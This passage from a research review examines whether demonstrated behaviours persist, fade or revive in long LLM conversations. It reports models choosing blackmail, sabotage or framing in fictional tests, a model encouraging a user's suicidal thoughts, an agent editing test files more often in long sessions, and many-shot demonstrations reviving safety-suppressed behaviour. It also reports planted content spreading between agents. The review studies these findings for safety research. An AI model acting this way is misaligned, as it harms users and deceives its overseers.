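*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found almost no fading on average. Its benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, gives a model one lasting rule, continues with related requests that never repeat the rule, and then checks whether a reply both follows it and does what the user has just asked. Across seven models, the success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, a difference of fewer than two replies out of the 175 at each turn.

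Most of the failures came from one model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, which produced 47 of the 79 and succeeded only 62.4% of the time. DeepSeek-v4-Flash had none. Gemini's success rate fell from 64% at turn 3 to 54% at turn 12, but length is not the main cause of its failures, because it was already failing about a third of the time at turn 3.

For each failure, Zhu and Yuan copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to state the rule. It could do so in 88.6% of cases, and in 84.4% when Gemini was excluded, so that weak model doesn't explain the result. For instance, a model might write an answer with an extra introduction, then correctly state that its answers should have three bullet points.

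These models had not lost the information, which is evidence against simple forgetting. It is weaker evidence against attention decay. A question about the rule directs the model back to it, so the model may attend to the rule much more than it would when asked for a recipe.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. Canaverde and colleagues mostly tested open-weight models, some with only 4 billion parameters, while Zhu and Yuan mostly tested the larger models from each developer. In *SEQUOR*'s random condition, accuracy fell by 9% and 13% for the two best models, and most of the others finished below 60%. But the developer's name doesn't predict how well a model does, since one Gemini model came first in *SEQUOR* and another came last in StateTrack-Bench.

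Success rates changed little with conversation length when Zhu and Yuan retested their six better models on numerical, format and logical rules. The rate was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. With only 72 replies at each depth, the final drop amounts to a few replies. Numerical rules had the lowest success rate at turn 50, 79.2%, although the models could state them every time. All five failures on these rules involved counting something within the reply, and some may be ordinary counting mistakes that the same models would also make in a first reply.

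The tasks differ too. *SEQUOR* uses only rules that go against what models normally do, and its simulated users move from one everyday question to another. StateTrack-Bench includes facts about the user, which don't conflict with models' default behaviour, and models retained these best. They did worst on logical rules, such as a policy that applies only under a stated condition.

The effect of demonstrations can also fade considerably while the success rate stays high. In the worked example of the dose formula, 64 demonstrations add 8 to the log odds, against a default of −4, and the behaviour appears 98% of the time. If that contribution shrank by a quarter as the conversation went on, the behaviour would still appear 88% of the time. The rate would fall to 50% if the contribution shrank by half, and to 12% if it shrank by three quarters. The effect could therefore be weakening at the same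 rate in a strong model that looks stable at turn 12 and a weak one that shows the behaviour less and less often, but from different starting points.

Testing whether an effect fades requires a measurement before the conversation starts. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tested an instruction meant to stop an assigned persona from affecting traits it didn't mention. Over ten turns, including seven neutral exchanges about shopping, the instruction kept this spillover within the set limit for three of eight models. Four of the other five had already exceeded the limit at the first turn, before the shopping exchanges. If they had been tested only at turn 10, these four would have looked like cases of drift.

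### Personas fade towards the default

Among these studies of assigned personas, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran the longest conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, they assigned seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and a vampire, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

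The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and became more likely to mention that they were language models. The loss was greater in the dialogues about ordinary tasks. On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. Even the longest dialogues filled no more than about three quarters of a model's context window, so a lack of space did not cause these changes.

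Fading partly improved safety. The models with personas were at first more willing than the default assistant to answer harmful questions, but they refused more of them as the dialogue went on. If the reckless role Gemini took on after Liu and colleagues' financial demonstrations behaves like an assigned persona, a long run of ordinary requests should weaken it too. Carryover may also strengthen the default, since each ordinary reply stays in the history as another example of ordinary behaviour.

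### Does drift level off?

A behaviour that fades need not fade completely. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. They compare the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens, q, with those that GPT-4.1 gives after the same conversation, p. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

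```
D  =  Σ q(y) · log[ q(y) / p(y) ]
```

They describe how the divergence changes from one turn to the next with a simple equation:

```
D(t+1)  =  D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)
```

The term g is the systematic change in the divergence, η is random noise and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is small and negative when it is large, the divergence settles around a level D\*, where g is zero.

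For example, suppose that g(D) = 10 − 0.5D, with no noise. A divergence that started at 4 would rise to 12, 16, 18 and 19 over the next four turns, approaching 20. A reminder that subtracted 1.5 every turn would lower the final level to 17. A single reminder would subtract 1.5 only once, and the divergence would then climb back towards 20, halving the remaining gap each turn.

Dongre and colleagues also give a bound on the distance from the equilibrium:

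```
|D(t) − D*|  ≤  λ^t · |D(0) − D*|  +  (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)
```

λ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each turn (0.5 in the example), ε is the largest possible noise and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. They call this an "interpretive bound", and it can't be literally true for strong reminders. If δ̄ is larger than ε, the right-hand side eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be less than a negative number.

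In the main experiment, models played customers with a goal, such as booking a flight. The researchers estimated the equilibrium divergence from how the divergence at each turn related to the change that followed. When they restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and profile, and these ratings also rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5 across the models tested.

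This is weak evidence that drift levels off, although the idea is plausible. The runs lasted only about ten turns. In any noisy series, an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one, so the divergence can seem to be pulled back even when nothing is pulling it. Much of the divergence may also be unrelated to drift, because Llama and GPT-4.1 would choose different words from the first turn. And since GPT-4.1 read the same conversation, any drift that affected both models equally would not show up in the comparison.

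### When and how to remind

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of reminders in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, judge models rated how strongly the student's latest messages expressed ADHD symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

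Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, while others had them only when the score had moved too far from its starting point. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin to have an effect.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
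| Full persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the models only after they drifted worked no better than reminding them on a fixed schedule. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because the models drifted so often that most of these conversations had more than the fixed schedule's three. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than telling the model to remember it.

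The specific instructions did best by far. A separate model wrote each one after seeing which symptoms the student was showing too little or too much, but this feedback came from the same judges and questionnaire that the researchers used to measure the result. The 87% therefore partly measures how well a model can correct its score when told what the judges are looking for.

The effect of the general reminders was short-lived. With the fixed schedule, the score barely changed from one rating to the next when a reminder came between them, and fell by about 5 points when none did. This looks more like a series of brief corrections than a move to a better equilibrium. However, Leins and colleagues removed each reminder from the context after one reply, so the effect had little chance to last, whereas a reminder that a user types into an ordinary chat stays in the history.

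Without reminders, the score dropped by about 8 points between the first two ratings, then by about 2.4 points per rating, and was still falling at turn 28. Leins and colleagues suggest that customers and booking agents may limit drift by repeatedly mentioning the goal, whereas a friend's questions never restate the persona. The decline may also overstate how much of the persona the models lost, because the judges saw only the latest four messages and a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to mention it again.

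Reminders also helped in StateTrack-Bench, where restating the rule after a failure fully restored compliance in 53% of cases for Gemini-3.1-Pro and in 67% to 100% of cases for the other models that had failed. But when the user had changed the rule and an automatic reminder still contained the old version, models followed the old version 74.3% of the time.

### Coding chats and therapy chats

The topic of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* tracked the internal states of three open-weight models during conversations with simulated users. The researchers first had each model play 275 roles and recorded its average internal state in each. They then subtracted the average across these roles from the model's state when it answered as its normal self, which gave a direction they called the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards the assistant's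 end of the axis, while bard and ghost lie towards the other end.

The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing chats, the models moved slightly along the axis but stayed in the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI, they moved far towards the other end. The pattern was the same in all three models, and with three different models playing the user.

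The latest user message predicted a model's position well, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, but it accounted for only 10% of the variation in how the position changed from the previous reply. The model stayed close to its assistant state when users asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits. It moved away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed it to say what its existence felt like.

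This suggests that coding chats are stable because users ask for an ordinary assistant's help in almost every message, while therapy chats drift because users keep asking for something else, and their messages often become more intense. Length still has an indirect effect, since what a user writes at turn 12 depends on the first 11 turns. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress became increasingly attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

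The axis is also somewhat related to harmful behaviour in general. When researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, models that had started further from the assistant's end complied more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Limiting how far the internal state could move along the axis reduced harmful replies to role-based attacks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on ability tests.

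These conversations contained no demonstrations. But if the latest message affects demonstrated behaviour as much, a model shown curt replies about cooking should quickly stop being curt when the user asks for a detailed explanation of code, and stay curt longer when the user keeps asking quick questions.

Even a long coding session can change how a model talks about itself. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long, real coding-agent sessions, copied them at various points and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A model that might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat might name Python and give reasons after a coding session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after one long session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

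The shift was already present at the earliest point tested, and it often didn't grow after that. Replacing old messages with a summary (compaction) didn't reliably remove it. Parts of unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be a history full of real work, whatever the project. *The Assistant Axis* measured models while they were helping with code and did not ask them about themselves afterwards, so its results don't contradict these.

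### Unrelated text after demonstrations

Very few studies have put unrelated text between demonstrations and a test question. One of the oldest and most direct, *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021), measured whether a sentence with a particular grammatical structure makes a model more likely to expect that structure again. The researchers placed the example at different positions in a context of four sentences and filled the other positions with unrelated sentences such as "you might come". The effect weakened with distance. It was still fairly strong at the greatest distance for the choice between active and passive, but it dropped sharply after only a few short sentences for the choice between "gave her the book" and "gave the book to her".

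Studies of where demonstrations sit in a prompt have had mixed results. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) tested ten open-weight models on eight tasks and found that demonstrations near the start of the prompt gave more accurate and more stable answers than those near the end. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a strong advantage for the most recent example. A single correct demonstration outweighed seven misleading ones if it came last but had no effect if it came first. Neither result is much evidence about long conversations, because the distances were short and the subject didn't change.

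Old demonstrations can interfere with a new task. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small models to infer a mathematical function from examples. The models predicted a curved function less accurately when they had first seen more examples of a straight-line function. Examples of the new function reduced the error, but each additional one helped less.

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tests a setting closer to an ordinary chat. The researchers inserted misleading content at the start, followed it with distracting messages, and checked at intervals up to turn 20 whether the model still acted on the misleading content. They report that the effect persists, but they studied planted content rather than demonstrations, and in the longer test they ran each combination of model, content and turn only five times.

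Filler can also change a model's behaviour. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), a neutral passage before a web-browsing task substantially changed how the model behaved. A test of fading therefore needs a comparison run with the filler but no demonstrations.

The multi-turn tests in developers' own safety reports mostly measure how well a model keeps its default behaviour under pressure, not how long a demonstrated behaviour lasts. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns to get harmful help, and the new model resisted them better than earlier ones. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes updated multi-turn safety tests, with overall results similar to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model could do very well on these tests whether it kept a harmless demonstrated habit for hundreds of turns or lost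 it after two.

Ding and colleagues came closest to a direct test on current models when they tried to reverse the shift in their coding sessions. They inserted a short scripted exchange that reminded the model it was an assistant and demonstrated one answer in the expected form. This restored the usual assistant style in nearly all the models they measured, and they detected no weakening over the stretches of conversation they tested. Unlike most demonstrations, this one had the advantage of coming with an explicit reminder and supporting the model's default. Placebo exchanges also suggested that a brief interruption resets a model's style in general, so the demonstration may have contributed little to the lasting effect.

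## Can the effect outlast the demonstrations that caused it?

A model with unchanged weights returns to its default behaviour once the demonstrations and everything after them are gone from the context. The model's own replies can preserve the effect after the demonstrations are gone, as can a summary, a memory file or a script that an agent has saved. A developer can also train the model on the demonstrated behaviour, which makes it part of a new default.

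### The model's own replies

In the worked example of the dose formula, 64 demonstrations raise the rate of a behaviour from 2% to 98%. Suppose the behaviour is curtness, and the model then writes 16 curt replies. If someone deletes the demonstrations but keeps those replies, and each reply has as much effect as one of the demonstrations, the formula predicts that half of the model's next answers will be curt. No published study seems to have run exactly this test, but several have measured how much a model's earlier replies affect its later ones.

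Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, simulated conversations in which a user asks a series of questions, and recorded whether each reply showed the behaviour being tested. They tested refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, with two sets of questions for each. Any wrong answer to a factual question counted as hallucination. In the sycophancy tests, the user proposed either a correct answer with a lot of self-doubt or a wrong answer with great confidence, and a reply counted as sycophantic if it went along with that doubt or confidence. They ran 100 conversations of 20 turns for each set of questions on each of three open-weight models, which had between 8 billion and about 20 billion parameters.

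The researchers then modelled the conversations as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Here there are two states, since the behaviour is either present or absent in a reply. Their measure of carryover is the sum of the two probabilities of staying put. For refusal, it is:

```
S  =  P(refuse | refused last time)  +  P(comply | complied last time)
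```

If the last reply makes no difference, the model refuses at the same rate r in both cases, so S = r + (1 − r) = 1. Any excess over 1 is the difference that the last reply makes:

```
S − 1  =  P(refuse | refused last time)  −  P(refuse | complied last time)
```

The table gives averages over the three models. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the questions were in random order.

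| Behaviour and questions | Present again after present | Absent again after absent | Sum | Sum in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 1.09 |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Sycophancy: doubtful user, right answer | 0.55 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Sycophancy: confident user, wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Hallucination: Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
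| Hallucination: TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.12 | 1.01 |

The sum averaged 1.31 in the main experiment. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after refusing and 33% of the time after complying.

In a Markov chain, the effect of one refusal on the chance of another shrinks by the same factor at every turn. It would be 57 points after one turn, then 32 (0.57²), 19, 11 and 6, halving about every 1.2 turns. The effect probably lasts a little longer than this, because Simhi and colleagues found that replies two and three turns back had small effects of their own, which the chain leaves out. The chain also can't describe a habit that strengthens as examples of it accumulate, which the dose formula predicts.

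### Is it the history or the questions?

The main figures are hard to attribute to carryover, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions one after another. For example, a model with no memory might always refuse questions about weapons and always answer questions about gossip. If it received ten questions about weapons, then ten about gossip, and so on, it would repeat its previous behaviour nine times out of ten, and S would be 1.8.

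Shuffling the questions reduced the average sum from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. That may be partly true, but the model with no memory would show the same drop, since shuffling also separates the similar questions. Their results were similar to the main ones when the topic matched one turn back but not two turns back, which both explanations predict.

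A better control compares replies to the same question after different histories. Simhi and colleagues did this only for Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that had followed both a reply with the behaviour and a reply without it. The sums were 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 for both kinds of hallucination. All are above 1, so some carryover remains, but for refusal the gap is 5 to 17 points, far below the 57 to 59 points in the main experiment. The main figures are averages over three models, so part of the difference could come from Llama itself. At 17 points, the effect of one refusal would fall to about 3 points after two turns.

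The context affected some answers. The models always chose the most probable token, so if Llama answered the same question differently in two conversations, the difference almost certainly came from the earlier turns. Llama did this with 10% of the repeated questions from SORRY-Bench and 16% of those from Do-Not-Answer. But the user's earlier questions also differed between these conversations. A model might be more likely to refuse a borderline question after a question about explosives, whether or not it had refused the one about explosives.

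Simhi and colleagues also looked inside the models and argue that history "geometrically traps" them. They measured the angle between a model's average internal states with and without a behaviour. The angle was largest for refusal, which also had the highest sums, and the correlation between angle and sum was 0.78 across models and datasets. I would expect the same correlation without any trap, because a behaviour that depends strongly on the question should have a distinct internal state and also come in runs when similar questions are next to each other. When the questions were in random order, the sums fell almost to 1 but the angles hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown causation.

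Each conversation also opened with one invented example. For refusal, this was the reply "I refuse to answer that question." A comparison without that example would have shown whether a single demonstration still had an effect many turns later.

### Deleting the replies

Changing the model's earlier replies while leaving the user's messages alone is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of those replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and has the same model write its final answer again. Because this also shortens the history, the paper includes a separate control for length.

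*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) applies a similar method to conversations about videos. Deleting a model's earlier replies improved the accuracy of its final answer in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Deletion also brings the user's messages closer together, which might help by itself, so the researchers hid the replies from five of the models while keeping everything else in its original position. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points. Incorrect earlier replies also biased later answers. These results are much better evidence of carryover than runs of refusals, although they concern mistakes rather than values.

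In an example from *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a user who has been working with UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, asks the model to switch to another method, t-SNE. When its previous reply is in the context, the model copies a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code and introduces a bug. It writes correct code without that reply.

Deleting replies doesn't always work, because users refer back to them. A request to "make the second one shorter" makes no sense once the list has been deleted. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) finds that dropping the replies works when the user's messages are self-contained and fails when they aren't. It proposes a separate analyser that reconstructs the user's request from the user's messages alone, because problems in the assistant's replies turned out to be "contagious".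 A model that summarises a conversation full of curt or reckless replies could pick up those traits in the same way.

### Where a long exchange ends up

When two models talk to each other, they write nearly all the text in the context, so there is little other text to counteract carryover. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, with either a copy of themselves or a different model. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, and used these lists to compare where the debates ended.

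Debates between copies of the same model began similarly and ended in a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. This also happened when the copies had neutral rather than opposing roles, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

Their numerical score is less convincing. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They treat a result above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate. But almost any two sets of points give a ratio above 1, and two identical sets give exactly 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

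The behavioural evidence is easier to interpret. Another model rated the replies for various traits from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest for commenting on the conversation itself, averaging 0.33 against 0.12 for the next model. Its partners also commented on the conversation more when they debated Claude than when they debated themselves. Flattery spread similarly from GPT-4o mini and two other models.

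The best-known attractor comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each reply slightly exaggerated the warmth of the one before. Carryover doesn't always escalate like this. In Ko and Geiping's debates with neutral roles, each model's stated opinion settled at its own level instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

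If conversations tend towards the same behaviour however they start, a demonstrated behaviour should last only when it is close to what the model would have done anyway. This would fit the long dialogues studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, in which assigned personas faded towards the model's default. The claim about demonstrations is still a prediction, because Ko and Geiping didn't start their debates with different demonstrations.

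### Summaries, notes and saved files

Agents often work through many tasks in one session, and software summarises the older messages when the context fills up. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compared this way of working with starting a fresh session for every task. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro worked through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or up to 40 programming tasks in a row, keeping their conversation history and saved files from one task to the next.

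All three models wrote 20% to 60% less text per task than in fresh sessions. In the personal-assistant tasks, the reduction began with the second task, long before the context was full. Much of the reduction was probably sensible, since a model that has already explored a code repository has less need to explore it again. Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost as accurate as in fresh sessions. DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average, and in the programming tasks it edited existing test files about ten times as often as in fresh sessions.

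Summaries removed only part of the change. Before a summary, DeepSeek wrote 29% as much text in the programming tasks as it did in a fresh session. In the two tasks after the summary, it wrote 46% as much. The remaining change could have come from the summary or from the agent's files, which also survived. A context window of one million tokens instead of 200,000 kept more of the original history, but accuracy on the programming tasks was lower for all three models, and DeepSeek's was 15.1 points below its level in fresh sessions.

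A saved file can preserve a mistake after the agent has lost the context in which it arose. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks. Froger and colleagues found that, across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had retrieved everything. They did not assign scripts to tasks at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the tasks.

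The wording of a note affects how much influence it has. In *When Interpretations Persist*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that watches video from a person's point of view and tracks where the person is looking. Before each new question, the assistant received three notes about earlier events. The notes always covered the same events but took one of three forms: the assistant's original short answer, a fluent interpretation of what the person was doing, or an interpretation that separated what the assistant had observed from what it had inferred and what was uncertain.

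| Form of the notes | Wrong notes spoiled a correct answer | Correct notes fixed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 7.3% | 41.5% |
| Fluent interpretation | 13.7% | 50.6% |
| Observation and inference separated | 6.0% | 47.9% |

Fluent interpretations made the past more influential, with both good and bad effects. They also added claims that the short answers didn't contain, so fluency alone may not explain the difference. The third form avoided most of the harm and kept most of the benefit. By analogy, "the assistant gave eight short answers about cooking" should affect a later chat less than "the user likes very short answers", although both could summarise the same eight demonstrations.

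How long the effect lasts also depends on the type of content. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* compared planted preferences, personas, instructions and false facts. The table shows how many times out of five runs the model acted on the planted content right after receiving it and 20 turns later.

| Planted content | Two Qwen2.5-coder models (each) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
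| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 |
| Persona, such as a pirate | 5, then 0 | 3, then 5 |
| Instruction | 0, then 0 | 0, then 5 |
| False fact | 0, then 5 | 0, then 0 |

Only the preferences lasted in all three models. In some cases the content had no effect at first but did at turn 20, so an immediate test would have missed it. Nothing indicates that the researchers removed the planted text from the history, so these results show only that some content can still have an effect after 20 turns if it remains in the context. They do not show whether the effect would last if the text were deleted.

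Another experiment in the same work comes closer to testing whether the effect outlasts the demonstrations. Four agents with separate contexts worked in sequence, and the researchers planted content only with the first. The share of runs with contaminated output rose from 40% at the first agent to 75% at the last. The contamination could have reached later agents through messages, tool results or a shared registry of tools. The registry might have held the planted content itself, so the behaviour may not have spread from one agent's replies to another's.

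### Training the behaviour into the weights

Summaries and files still work through the context. Context distillation removes that dependence. It trains a model without the demonstrations to behave as the original model did with them. In the notation used earlier for curt replies, the goal is:

```
P_new(curt | x)  ≈  P_old(curt | D, x)
```

In older versions of the method, a "teacher" model that can see D writes the replies, and a "student" model that can't see D learns to reproduce them. The student then practises only on the teacher's text and gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, changed the procedure:

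1. The student reads the question x and writes a reply without seeing D.
2. The teacher, usually a frozen model, reads D, x and the student's reply. At each token of the reply, it computes its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Dongre and colleagues used to measure drift, with the student in place of the drifting model and the teacher in place of GPT-4.1. The divergence is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher, so training mainly makes the student less likely to write things that the teacher wouldn't.

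Ye and colleagues tested this with long system prompts for answering medical questions and recognising unsafe text. The table gives accuracy in percent. Only the second column shows results with the system prompt in context during the test.

| Model and task | Original | With the prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
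| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

The distilled models kept the benefit of the prompt after it was removed. They even outperformed the prompted models, perhaps because they had practised on thousands of questions like those in the test. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully a distilled model reproduces the prompted model's behaviour. A distilled model could score well and still lose the prompt's effects on tone or caution.

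The training had few side effects. In a related experiment, Ye and colleagues distilled notes that models had written about their own attempts at maths problems and simple games. Models trained with the new method scored within about 0.6 points of the original model on a separate instruction-following test. These contexts were all instructions or notes, but the same procedure would work with demonstrations as D.

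The text that the student trains on must leave out the prompt. *P^2O* (2026) used helpful prompts to improve a small model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. With distillation, which removed the prompts from the training text, the model averaged 65.2% on reasoning tests without the prompts. When the prompts were left in the training text, it averaged 55.6%, below the 60.5% it reached with ordinary reinforcement learning. It had apparently learned to reason well only when given a prompt.

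### How far trained changes generalise

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used something close to context distillation to improve Claude's values. Their tests put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on various sets of example conversations.

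| Training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with replies written under extra instructions | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

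Training on demonstrations of good behaviour had little effect by itself, even though every demonstration showed the assistant rejecting a temptation much like those in the test. Training worked better with replies that a model had written under a system prompt about, for example, honesty and respect for rules. The researchers removed this prompt before training, so it could affect the trained model only through the replies, which more often explained why the harmful option was wrong. This is a form of context distillation that uses finished text instead of probabilities, and the result suggests that the reasons given in a demonstration matter as much as the action it shows.

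The advice examples generalised best. In them, a user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so they are quite unlike the test, where Claude has to act. They still matched the effect of 28 times as much data from near-copies of the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-copies of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training a behaviour into the weights makes it independent of the original examples but doesn't guarantee that it will generalise to new situations.

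Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which the models continued to improve. However, that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Later training that rewarded something else would be a harder test of durability.

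The trained values still depended partly on context. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the story was not named Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

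## Can opposite demonstrations or instructions reverse the effect?

Training can give a model a default behaviour that needs no examples. Bad demonstrations in a later conversation may still override a good default for as long as they stay in the context, and good demonstrations or a new instruction can reverse their effect. Overriding good training should usually be harder than reversing the effect of bad demonstrations, because the model's default works against it.

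### Bringing back a suppressed behaviour

In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that enough demonstrations of an assistant breaking its safety rules can lead a safety-trained model to break them too. This suggests that safety training leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model and only makes it less likely. That idea is hard to test on a commercial model because outsiders don't know exactly what it learned before its safety training, so Arora and colleagues built small models whose training they controlled completely.

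The language models, the largest with 114 million parameters, were pre-trained on text drawn equally from five artificial sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits symbols, so it resembled an invented language with its own typical sequences. After pre-training, models with at least three layers could learn from context, becoming better at predicting the next sample from a source after several samples from it.

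The researchers then trained the models to favour the first source over the other four. They used ordinary fine-tuning on text from the first source alone for some models. For others, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one text in a pair more probable relative to the other. The preferred text always came from the first source and the rejected text from one of the other four. Finally, the researchers filled the context with samples from a suppressed source and measured how far its patterns came back.

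Their Bayesian dose law separates two ways the training might have worked. The training could lower the prior probability of a source, so the model needs more evidence before it expects that source. Or it could damage the model's knowledge of the source, so the model predicts it badly even after identifying it. A little fine-tuning changed the prior a lot but barely affected the knowledge, and samples in the context could then restore the suppressed patterns. Heavier fine-tuning also damaged the knowledge. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted. DPO changed the models' knowledge more than fine-tuning did, but not very selectively, since it also made them worse at predicting the source it was supposed to favour.

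Under this law, lowering a behaviour's prior does little to stop demonstrations from bringing it back. Suppose each demonstration triples the odds of the suppressed behaviour. If training cuts the initial odds by a factor of 1,000, about six more demonstrations make up for it, and a cut by a factor of a million takes about thirteen. If training removes the knowledge instead, the demonstrated answers are equally probable under both hypotheses. Each demonstration then leaves the odds unchanged, so no number of them brings the behaviour back. Real models give later demonstrations less weight, so suppression probably takes more demonstrations to undo than these figures suggest, but the difference between suppression and removal remains.

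Instruction tuning of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the prior for harmful behaviour but did not reduce the model's ability to relearn it, so the tuning seems to have suppressed the behaviour. The same pattern held for three undesirable personas. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may use too little computing power for instruction tuning, compared with pre-training, to change what a model knows.

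The division into prior and knowledge is only as reliable as the law it comes from, and the three rival curves, without separate terms for the two, fitted the fine-tuned toy models at least as well. The recovery is evidence that the knowledge survived, and it doesn't depend on the law. A model that had lost a behaviour would have to relearn it from the examples, which should take longer than reviving a behaviour it had kept.

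### Training a model not to follow the examples

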